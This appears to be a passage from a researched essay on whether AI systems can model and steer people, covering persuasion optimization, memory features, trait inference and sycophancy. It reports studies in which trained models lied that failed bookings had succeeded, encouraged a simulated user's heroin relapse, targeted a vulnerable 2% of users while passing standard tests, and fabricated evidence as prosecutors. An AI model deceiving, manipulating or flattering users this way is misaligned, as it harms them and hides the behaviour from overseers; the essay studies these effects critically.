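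The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicted how much each turn would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

This selection added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 with two open models from Meta. The smaller model, with eight billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Selection added only 0.6 points on average with models whose developers had already done extensive further training after the initial training, such as GPT-4.5, and in one of two studies it added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between.

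Selection made the open models state about one more checkable fact per conversation. Instructing models to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. So adding a sentence or two to the prompt helped about as much as scoring a dozen replies at every turn, although the two averages come from different sets of models. Similarly, in the competition with the two squares, a few rules from psychologists did as well as a trained adversary.

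Developers can also spend computation on larger models. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believe are the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

### Why a better model can beat a longer search

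A simple calculation shows how the length of a search and the quality of the surrogate combine. It is an illustration and not a result from any of these studies. A system writes n candidate messages. Each has a predicted effect, which comes from the surrogate, and a real effect, which nobody knows yet. Both are in standard deviations above or below the average message, and they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. A message with a predicted effect of p then has an expected real effect of r × p. The system sends the message with the highest prediction, so

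$$E[\text{real effect}] = r \times E[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)]$$

where the Zs are n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates | Expected highest prediction | Real effect if r = 0.2 | Real effect if r = 0.4 | Real effect if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 3.89 |

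Scoring 10,000 candidates instead of 100 takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the real effect by about half. Doubling the correlation doubles the effect. A system that scores 100 candidates would have to score about two million to double the effect through search alone. Ten candidates with a correlation of 0.8 produce a larger real effect than a million with a correlation of 0.2.

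The correlation in the formula is across messages for the same audience, and measures whether the ones that the surrogate rates higher work better. The low correlations that Peng and colleagues reported were across people, so they don't determine its value. The correlation of 0.92 that Park and colleagues found across five experiments is more relevant, but those experiments differed greatly from one another, and ranking a dozen similar replies is probably much harder.

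The formula also gives a rough estimate of what a longer search might have achieved in the political conversations. The expected maximum of 12 draws is 1.63. If everything else stayed the same, scoring 10,000 replies per turn would raise the gain from 2.3 points to about 5.5, using more than 800 times the computation. That would be a substantial effect, but the estimate assumes that the reward model is as accurate for very unusual replies as for ordinary ones.

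The message a search selects will probably have a smaller effect than the surrogate predicts. A message can score high because it is good or because the surrogate overestimates it, and a longer search finds more of both kinds. If predicted effects vary as widely as real ones and the correlation between them is 0.4, the highest-scoring of 10,000 messages has a predicted effect 3.85 standard deviations above the mean but a real effect only 1.54 above it. The surrogate greatly overestimates this message even if, across all messages, its errors are too low as often as too high.

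Longer searches keep improving the real result in this calculation, but if the scoring is flawed, they can make it worse. Suppose one message in a thousand contains an odd phrase that gives it the highest possible score but has no effect on people, while the rest follow the formula with r = 0.4. With 10 candidates, such a message will rarely appear, and the expected real effect is 0.61. With 100, it is 0.91. With 1,000, the system will probably find at least one faulty message and send it, so the expected effect drops to 0.48. With 10,000, it is practically zero.

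This may also help explain why Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did less well with people than with the surrogate in the two-square task. The adversary was trained to find tactics that worked on the surrogate, and some of those tactics probably relied on the surrogate's mistakes, so it was likely to do worse with people even if the new participants were just like the earlier ones.

A company with many users can limit the damage by using the surrogate only to shortlist 20 messages, then testing those on small groups of real people. Messages that scored well only because of the surrogate's errors will mostly fail this test. The test requires access to people, which extra computation can't supply.

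### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers train a language model to please its users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama model from Meta that already had safety training. The model held conversations with simulated users, who rated its replies. These users were also language models, either another copy of Llama or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained the model towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then repeated the process with the updated model.

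In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a temptation, such as returning to heroin before an important evening at work, and the model learned to encourage them because they rated it more highly when it did. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were unsure about, and to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Nobody told the model to manipulate users, and the search that produced this behaviour was small by industry standards.

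The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations vulnerable in this way. The other 98% rated sound advice more highly. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. In one comparison, two versions of a chef called Mateo sent the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model's notes described one as independent and the other as gullible. The model supported the first in dealing with his anger and told the second that his family and staff were to blame.

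Training favours this kind of targeting because a model that can tell the two groups of users apart can get high ratings from both, while a policy that treats everybody the same has to give up ratings from one or the other. In further tests where half of the users were vulnerable, the model could also identify them from arbitrary traits, from small differences in their first message or from their second message, though it had slightly more trouble in some of these tests.

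Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently than before training. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, which did little even when it made up three-quarters of the total. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

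The vulnerable users were simulated. The researchers had written the instructions that made them reward harmful advice, and the model's notes contained the information that identified them. The experiment shows that a system can learn through training to exploit a small group like this if the group exists and the system can recognise it. It doesn't show how many real people would respond this way, or how easily a system could identify them. Williams and colleagues say that testing real users would have been costly and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human evaluators when less was at stake.

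#### Later work

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey dating back to 1674. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction from a fixed list of evidence. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's stated probability of conviction rose.

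Stubborn jurors began with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt. The smaller of two prosecutor models raised this to about 59% on average before training and about 96% after 100 training steps. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. After training, the model also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two settings on which it had not trained. The best remedy Wei and colleagues found combined instructions about acceptable methods, some honest examples and a penalty for dishonest methods.

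Some of this improvement may come from weaknesses in the simulated juror. For example, the phrase "I urge you to update your belief" became more common. It suits a language model that has to report a number after every turn, but a human juror would probably find it strange. Selection by the reward model added about 2 points in conversations with real people, while training added 37 points with simulated jurors. The two studies differed in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the gap is a good reason not to expect a 37-point gain with people.

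A developer can check whether a policy relies on the faults of one surrogate by trying it on another. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained against one surrogate also became more persuasive to two from other companies, so it had learned something more general. But surrogates may share faults. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) points out that real people resist persuasion for different reasons. One person may have a settled belief, another may feel the message threatens her identity, and a third may dislike pressure. Most tests with simulated people largely ignore these differences. If all the surrogates are persuaded by the same argument for reasons that don't apply to people, testing on more of them won't reveal the problem.

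### How far people reason

A guessing game gives a rough measure of how much reasoning people do about one another. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random, with an average of 50, should pick 33. If she expects them to pick 33 too, she should pick 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, and many were close to 33 or 22. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong later found that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fitted people's behaviour in many games.

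A program can carry out as many steps of reasoning as its designers like, but if it reasoned all the way to the end, it would pick 0 and lose. With an average of 37, the winning number is about 25. To win, the program has to predict how far the other players will reason, which it can learn to do from records of human play. Similarly, Foerster and colleagues' second-order agents gained nothing from an extra level of reasoning when their opponents didn't use it.

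Limited reasoning also matters less when people can learn from results. Nagel's players repeated the game, and their guesses fell from one round to the next. People think harder about large decisions than small ones, and they can use computation other than their own. For example, someone negotiating a refund with a company's AI system can ask another AI system to suggest replies.

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) models rationality as computing power. (Xiaotie Deng is not the Deng who studied no-regret learners.) Each player commits to an endless sequence of actions that eventually repeats, and a player with more computing power has a longer repeating part. In matching pennies, suppose the player who wants the coins to match can repeat a pattern of four, and the other a pattern of only two. If the second player repeats heads, tails, the first can copy this and win every round. If the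 first player repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, no pattern of two can do better than break even against it. The stronger player can exploit the weaker one if it knows the weaker one's pattern, and can protect itself even if the weaker one knows the stronger one's pattern.

However, a player repeating a pattern of three gains nothing against one repeating heads, tails. Over six rounds, each position in the pattern meets heads once and tails once, so half of the coins match whatever the pattern is. Li and Deng consider two players whose power keeps growing and stays nearly equal. They prove that if the players' power always differs slightly, the players can reach a stable outcome in every game, where the gain from changing strategy shrinks to nothing. If their power is exactly equal, in some games they can't, because each could always gain by adapting to the other's pattern. The value of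 a lead in computing power in this model therefore depends on how the two patterns fit together. The players commit to their sequences at the start and never learn, so the model describes a system with fixed parameters better than it describes a person.

### Planning a whole interaction

Hackenburg and colleagues' system chose each reply for its predicted effect on that turn. Planning the whole conversation would take much more computation. With 12 possible replies in each of seven turns, there are about 36 million sequences of replies, before counting the different answers a person might give. Finding the best plan would require a method that avoids checking them all.

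For some repeated games, there is probably no efficient way to find the best plan. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, studied an optimizer that knows everything about its opponent, a learner that always picks the action with the highest total score so far. They proved that the optimizer can't efficiently get arbitrarily close to the best plan in every game unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with their size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. But the proof relied on short games in which the best plan was ahead by a single point, so an efficient method might still come close enough for any practical purpose.

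*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) closed much of this gap. It shows that in general-sum games, where the players' interests may partly agree, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff unless P = NP. The total shortfall can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the game. Earlier work had shown this for one popular learning algorithm. The new result covers every learner that follows a fixed rule and is mean-based in a sufficiently strict sense. It holds even if the optimizer knows the rule exactly and can mix its actions in any proportions, while the plan it has to match uses only one action per round.

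#### Why the best plan is hard to find

The games in the proof can be described in terms of topics. The optimizer can build the learner's interest in a topic and later exploit it. Some pairs of topics conflict. The learner can follow one of the topics, ignore them all, or play an "alarm" action that belongs to a conflicting pair. Other alarms, each tied to a single topic, limit how much the optimizer can gain from that topic.

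For example, after a long opening phase, the learner's total might be −100 for following any topic and 0 for ignoring them all. The optimizer spends 150 rounds building interest in one topic, which raises that topic's total to 50, so the learner follows it. The optimizer then earns a point in each round it exploits this interest, but each of these rounds also lowers the topic's total by one. After about 50 points, the total is back to about 0, and the optimizer moves on to the next topic.

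The alarm for a conflicting pair starts at −150 and gains a point whenever the optimizer builds interest in either topic. If the optimizer uses only one topic, the alarm reaches 0 and does no harm. If it uses both, the alarm reaches 150, far above the second topic's 50, so the learner plays the alarm and the optimizer earns nothing from the second topic.

To earn as much as possible this way, the optimizer needs the largest set of topics in which no two conflict. This is the independent set problem, and even approximating the answer is NP-hard, so an efficient method would imply P = NP. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that it doesn't help to divide time into small portions across many topics to avoid the alarms, because anyone could read a large conflict-free set off any plan that earns enough.

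In games like this, the second premise helps a system much less than its raw speed suggests. If the only method were to check every combination of topics, each extra topic would double the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more topics.

#### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, planning far ahead is almost unnecessary. The value of the game is the average payoff per round that the optimizer can secure against any opponent. The optimizer can earn at least this much each round by choosing the best action against the learner's current mix of actions. Against a no-regret learner, no plan can raise the optimizer's total above the value times the number of rounds by more than the learner's regret.

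Matching pennies, for example, has a value of 0. If the learner is guaranteed to have at most 200 points of regret over 10,000 rounds, even a perfect plan earns at most 200 points, or 0.02 per round. The round-by-round method earns at least 0, so it trails a perfect plan by at most that amount. An optimizer can collect part of this small surplus by exploiting the learner's slowness to react, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that it can do so efficiently against some common learners.

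General-sum games have no such ceiling, and most interactions between people and software are general-sum. The student and the owners of the maths program both benefit if she learns fractions, even if they disagree about how many minutes she should spend on it.

#### What a worst-case result leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that always works, but a system may still find excellent plans in most of the games it plays. The 1,000-round game had a profitable plan that anyone could follow by hand. The hard games are artificial, and the number of actions in them grows with the number of rounds. Their payoffs are exact, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the games would still be hard if the payoffs were changed slightly at random.

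The loss in the proof is small in absolute terms, at most about 0.02 per round when the optimizer's payoffs run from 0 to 1. But it is a quarter of what a good plan is guaranteed to earn in the hard games where a large conflict-free set exists.

A system can also steer people without the best plan. An optimizer that knows the payoffs can easily compute the single strategy that earns the Stackelberg value, though a carefully timed sequence that earns more may be too hard to compute. The theorem also assumes a learner that keeps complete totals. The alarms work because those totals include every topic the optimizer has used, so someone with a short memory might be easier to plan against.

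Long plans have been difficult in practice too. Williams and colleagues tried to train their model over conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the model did not become significantly more harmful than when trained on one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long interactions improve.

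## What a long interaction history reveals

Someone who talks to a chatbot without a memory feature usually has more usable history of their conversations than the chatbot does, so the argument's third premise is false for this pair. She may remember last week's conversation, while the chatbot starts each one with no record of those before it. The company that runs the chatbot, however, may hold records of millions of conversations.

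What a long record reveals depends largely on whose it is and how the system uses it. A long record of one student might show that she gives up on maths at eight in the evening, but it contains few examples of any particular situation. Records pooled from millions of students can show very precisely what makes people carry on after two failures, but not whether it would work on her.

### What a chatbot keeps

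In the argument, the system adjusts its policy as it interacts with a person. Most deployed chatbots don't learn this way, because their developers fix the model's parameters before release. The model can still adapt within a conversation, because it receives the exchange so far each time it writes a reply. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian, its later recipes will probably leave out meat. But when she opens a new conversation, the model no longer has that text.

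Memory features carry some information from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple design that many current assistants use. Software turns earlier conversations into short statements, such as "the user is vegetarian", and inserts them as text before the user's next question. The model's parameters stay the same, so memory gives it more information about the user without training it how to use that information. A note might record that short explanations suited the user last time, but unless developers add a further training step, nothing makes the system favour the notes or replies that influenced her most.

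In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Only 4% of the entries followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one, with a word such as "remember" or "store". About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. These two figures are rough because a language model sorted the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time. Of all the entries, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said.

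OpenAI has since changed how this works. Its *Dreaming* announces a background process that draws on many conversations to keep a summary of each user up to date. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can read and correct the summary. They can also see which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. A user who reads her summary gains some of the knowledge that, under the first premise, she lacks.

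A chatbot's policy changes when developers train a new version, not while someone is talking to it. Developers may use conversation logs in this training. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations. One person's conversations are a tiny part of such a dataset, so the new version mostly learns what works on people like her.

### What a platform can learn from millions of people

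Logs can mislead about cause and effect. Suppose the maths program offers easy exercises to students who seem about to quit. The logs may show that students who received easy exercises left sooner than the others, even if the exercises kept some of them from quitting. The company can test whether easy exercises help by offering them to a random half of the students who seem about to quit and comparing how long each half stays.

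Such a test can detect very small effects if enough people take part. The numbers in the following example are invented, and the results come from a standard formula and not from a study. Half of all students carry on after two failures, and the company wants to know whether a new message would raise this to 51%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two proportions, each group needs

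$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

students. For 50% and 51%, this is about 39,000 per group. Larger effects need far fewer.

| Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 |

A platform with 100 million users can run the first test on less than 0.1% of them. To detect an equally small change in how the program responds to her, a student would need about 78,000 trials. At 20 a day, this would take almost eleven years, and the company would probably have replaced the program long before then. She could detect a change from 50% to 70% in about nine days. So she can discover that wrong answers bring easier work, which is a large effect, but she cannot notice most of the small adjustments that a platform makes.

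Small effects can also add up. Suppose the company tests 100 messages, of which ten raise the proportion by one point. It will find about eight of the ten, and about two of the other 90 will look helpful by chance. If the eight effects added together, 58% of students would carry on instead of 50%. They would probably overlap, so the total would be smaller.

The platform can't detect a one-point effect on a single student either, because she doesn't provide enough trials. Its knowledge of her becomes useful when it can match her with similar students. A message might have no effect on most students but raise the proportion from 50% to 60% among the 2% who are most anxious about failing. The average across all students would then rise by only 0.2 points, and a test would need about 980,000 people per group to detect it. If the platform can identify the anxious students beforehand, it needs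 only 385 of them per group. A short personal record may be enough to identify a new student as anxious, and the platform can then use the pooled data to choose her message. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model learned to target a vulnerable 2% of users in much the same way.

### Inferring traits from text

Identifying someone's demographic group can take little text. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. They then used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

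The model's F1 score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model's guesses about a group are right with how many of the group's members it finds. Country may have been the easiest partly because of language, since someone who writes in Portuguese probably lives in Brazil rather than one of the other three countries.

The first 5% of a person's history, about twenty messages for the median user, contained most of the information about country and gender. A longer record therefore adds little about these traits, but it is more likely to contain explicit statements. About a third of the messages originally sent contained personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

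The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify users who discussed technical topics as men and users who wrote fluent English as Americans. It misclassified half of the women as men and placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A system that chose its tactics based on such guesses would use the wrong ones on many people, and would repeatedly make the same mistakes with the same kinds of people.

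Intimate conversations reveal more about a person. The 2026 paper *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* tested a model on 240 synthetic conversations. The model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each one. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Real patients may be less forthcoming or less consistent than synthetic ones.

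People can also try to keep their records separate by using different names on different sites. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that looks for accounts belonging to the same person by comparing what people write under pseudonyms. At its best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of precision. A company could use such a method to combine several short histories into a longer one.

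Knowing who someone is reveals little about how she will respond, however, as Peng and colleagues found with twins that had only demographic facts.

### Predicting how a person will change

To steer someone, a system has to predict how they will respond to something new. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this separately from the easier task of working out what someone already thinks. They asked 54 people about health care, surveillance cameras and zoning, the rules on what may be built where. Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for altered situations, such as one in which surveillance footage was kept for only two days and checked only after problems. A chatbot also interviewed them about their views and asked follow-up questions.

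Language models read the interviews and answered 1,742 questions about the participants. For 356 questions, the model had to infer an opinion the person already held, such as whether more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. For the other 1,386, it had to predict the person's ratings in an altered situation. An answer to one of these counted as correct if it was within two points on the longer scale or one point on the shorter. As in Park and colleagues' study, some participants answered again two weeks later.

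| Source of the answers | Present views | Views in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best result with a language model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Same person two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The best result covers about 62% of the distance between the most common answer and people's own consistency on present views, but only 38% on new situations. The consistency figures are uncertain because they come from just 13 participants. The most recent models in the study, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so newer ones might do better.

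Li and colleagues also varied what GPT-4o knew about a participant before it predicted her views in a new situation. With only demographic facts, it was right 39.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. With her interview on the same topic, it was right 63.1% of the time, only five percentage points better than guessing the most common answer. The interview helped more in reducing the size of the errors. With it, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 1.29 points on average, compared with 2.54 for the most common answer.

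GPT-4o's accuracy was only 44.6% when it received the same person's interview on a different topic, and 39.3% when it received another person's interview on the right topic. Someone's comments on surveillance cameras apparently do very little to help a model predict her views on housing. This makes it harder to build a general model of a person from a long record, since much of the record will concern other subjects.

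Longer interviews did not reliably help either. Accuracy on present views was about five points higher with the full interview than with five questions and answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on new situations started at about 66% and stayed within one point of that. Many people had given their decisive reasons early, and their later answers mostly elaborated on them. For each topic, the full interview was the single best length for only two of the 54 participants.

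The models were much better at predicting the direction of a change than whether there would be one. On health care, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a person's view would change in only 49% of cases, and its errors leaned towards predicting no change. When a view did change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. An interview shows what someone cares about, but it may not show how much it would take to change her mind. Steering often depends on knowing that, as in Handina and colleagues' example.

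All of the new situations were hypothetical, and participants reported their own reactions. People may misjudge how they would respond to a real policy, so even a perfect score might not amount to predicting their behaviour. A platform that can observe real reactions has better evidence, at least for the changes it has already tried.

### Why records go stale

OpenAI lists staleness among the problems that arise when memory has to serve hundreds of millions of people over several years. In one of its examples, a note that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday is out of date the day after the party. Software can correct this note because it refers to a date, but most facts about a person stop being true without warning. The maths student may have been tired in the evenings because of a job, and she won't necessarily tell the program when she leaves that job.

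Summarising can also make temporary facts look permanent. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same 1,057 people whose traits Zaman and Garimella had tried to infer. They found that ChatGPT's memory tended to condense passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. For example, someone who asked about sleep during a week of exams could be recorded as having insomnia. ChatGPT created more than 95% of the entries without a request from the user, so many people may not know there is anything to correct.

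Suppose each fact in a profile has a 2% chance per month of becoming false. After a year, about 78% of the facts are still true, and after three years, only about 48%. A system that treats three-year-old facts as current will be wrong on about half of them.

Using only recent data avoids this problem but leaves less to learn from. If the maths program uses a student's last 100 failures to estimate how often she carries on after failing, the standard error is about five percentage points. With 10,000 failures, it would shrink to half a point. But at 20 failures a day, the data would go back about 500 days, to when she was learning different things and may have been easier to discourage. No amount of computation removes this trade-off between precise and up-to-date estimates for a single person. The platform can avoid it for a large group by running a new test this week.

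A record may also fail to show that a person has changed, because it describes her only under the conditions the system created. The maths program began to offer shorter sessions at eight o'clock because the student's results dropped at that hour. After she leaves her job, she may have plenty of energy in the evening. But the program still offers short sessions, she completes them, and the new data seem to confirm that short sessions suit her. To detect the change, the program would sometimes have to offer a long session even when its data point to a short one.

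Steering her can make the record less reliable. A message that brought her back the first time may annoy her the tenth, and its past success doesn't show when this will happen. If she realises that the message is a tactic, her earlier responses may become almost useless for predicting what she will do next.

### How history changes the chatbot

Stored history also affects how a chatbot behaves, and the clearest measured effect is that it agrees more with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters people more than it should. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot in place of their usual ones for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 queries each.

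Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten stories about personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no other information, with two weeks of a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from them. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

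| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Synthetic conversations of the same length about unrelated subjects also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the effect had nothing to do with the user. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of their larger effect. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference to how often it took her side.

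Understanding the user did matter when two of the models explained political issues. Students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but explanations moved closer to a student's views when the model had inferred those views accurately. 71% of the students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4's. So a chatbot needs some knowledge of a person to adopt their point of view, although it can flatter them without knowing much about them.

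The students used one chatbot for only two weeks, and the researchers built the memory profiles themselves because they could not test the companies' own memory features directly. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems on synthetic conversations. In each conversation, a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief about a scientific or moral question, which a model then had to answer. They counted how often the model gave the user's wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without any history.

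With the full conversation available, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes from each of the three memory systems instead, the rates were 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. On the science questions, no memory system pushed the rate above 4%. Mem0, which had the largest effect on moral questions, supplied the least text, an average of 47 tokens (word fragments) per conversation.

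Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what the notes leave out. Suppose a user says it is fine to read a partner's messages when worried, and the assistant objects. If the note records only that the user thinks this is fine, the objection is lost. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user or argued against her, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted her mistake. Notes could also improve answers. When the simulated user was right, models that had first got a moral question wrong switched to the correct answer at least 72% of the time.

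GPT-5.2 responded strongly to these notes, whereas Jain and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was unaffected by the students' profiles. The two findings may be compatible because the notes in the newer study contained the user's opinion on the very question the model had to answer, while the profiles described the students' lives in general. A model that ignores a general profile may still follow an opinion on the question itself.

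*PersistBench* reports a much higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on its tests for memory-induced sycophancy. But Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the ones that also worked on other models. Their result shows that such combinations exist for nearly every model, but not how often people run into them in ordinary use.

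In all of these studies, the user influences the chatbot, whereas the argument describes the chatbot influencing the user. A sycophantic chatbot uses its record of a user to match her views. It needs no plan to change her, but it could still affect what she believes if she takes its agreement as independent confirmation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that long conversations with AI can amplify delusion-related language, as the model accepts or elaborates on what the user has said. Giving the model a score for such language at each turn reduced or reversed the effect, so longer conversations don't inevitably amplify it.

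*Playing with the dials of belief* proposes that people treat a chatbot's statements as testimony, as they would a friend's, and give them more or less weight depending on how the chatbot is set up. Memory and a warm manner would increase that weight, so the same sentence would change a person's mind more if it came from a chatbot that remembered her. The paper offers this as a framework for thinking about AI-associated delusions and milder changes in conviction, and does not establish that memory has this effect. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same statements from chatbots that differ only in whether they appear to remember the user.

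## How well people can model AI systems

The first premise compares how well the system models the person with how well the person models the system. A system that models someone poorly could still have the advantage if that person models it even less well. People learn to predict behaviour mainly from other people, and a program may do a task very differently from a person.

### Predicting success and failure

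Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, asked 119 students to predict whether a spaceship in a game would land safely. The students first played 30 rounds, trying to land the spaceship between two flags on the Moon, and succeeded about one time in ten. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI system and 20 by a trained human operator. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the landing, and the students earned money for guessing how it ended.

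The students correctly predicted the outcome of the human operator's landings roughly 67% of the time, but the AI system's a little under 60% of the time. Each pilot landed safely in 60% of its recordings, so someone who guessed "success" every time would have predicted the AI system at least as well as the students did. Students who knew which pilot they were watching were as accurate as those who didn't. The AI system's technique seems to have confused them. The human operator usually steadied the craft above the landing pad and then descended, while the AI system tended to drift outside the flags and slide along the ground to the middle.

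The students were worse at predicting the AI system, but they estimated their accuracy to be about the same for both pilots. Those who had played the game well were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. This matters because someone who knows she has a poor model of a system can be careful with it.

However, the students never found out whether a guess was right, so the experiment measured first impressions. With feedback, they might have learned within a few dozen landings that sliding along the ground often works.

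### Predicting a language model

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly measured how well ordinary users predict a language model's answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how seeing a model get one question right or wrong affects people's judgement of its chances on another. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to trust it with.

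One reason is that a model's abilities don't cluster the way a person's do. If a colleague can estimate people's incomes from a few facts about them, she can probably guess their level of education too. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' performance varied greatly between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, so a few good answers on a subject are weak evidence about the next one.

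A model's own prediction of whether it will succeed at a task is only partly reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, although most models' estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from the others. A user could use such estimates to choose which answers to check first, but not to decide how many to check.

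*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) looked at whether models' descriptions of themselves match what they do. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). A model's description of itself seems to reflect mostly how AI models in general behave. Training a model on records of its own behaviour sometimes improved its self-predictions, but it also changed the behaviour.

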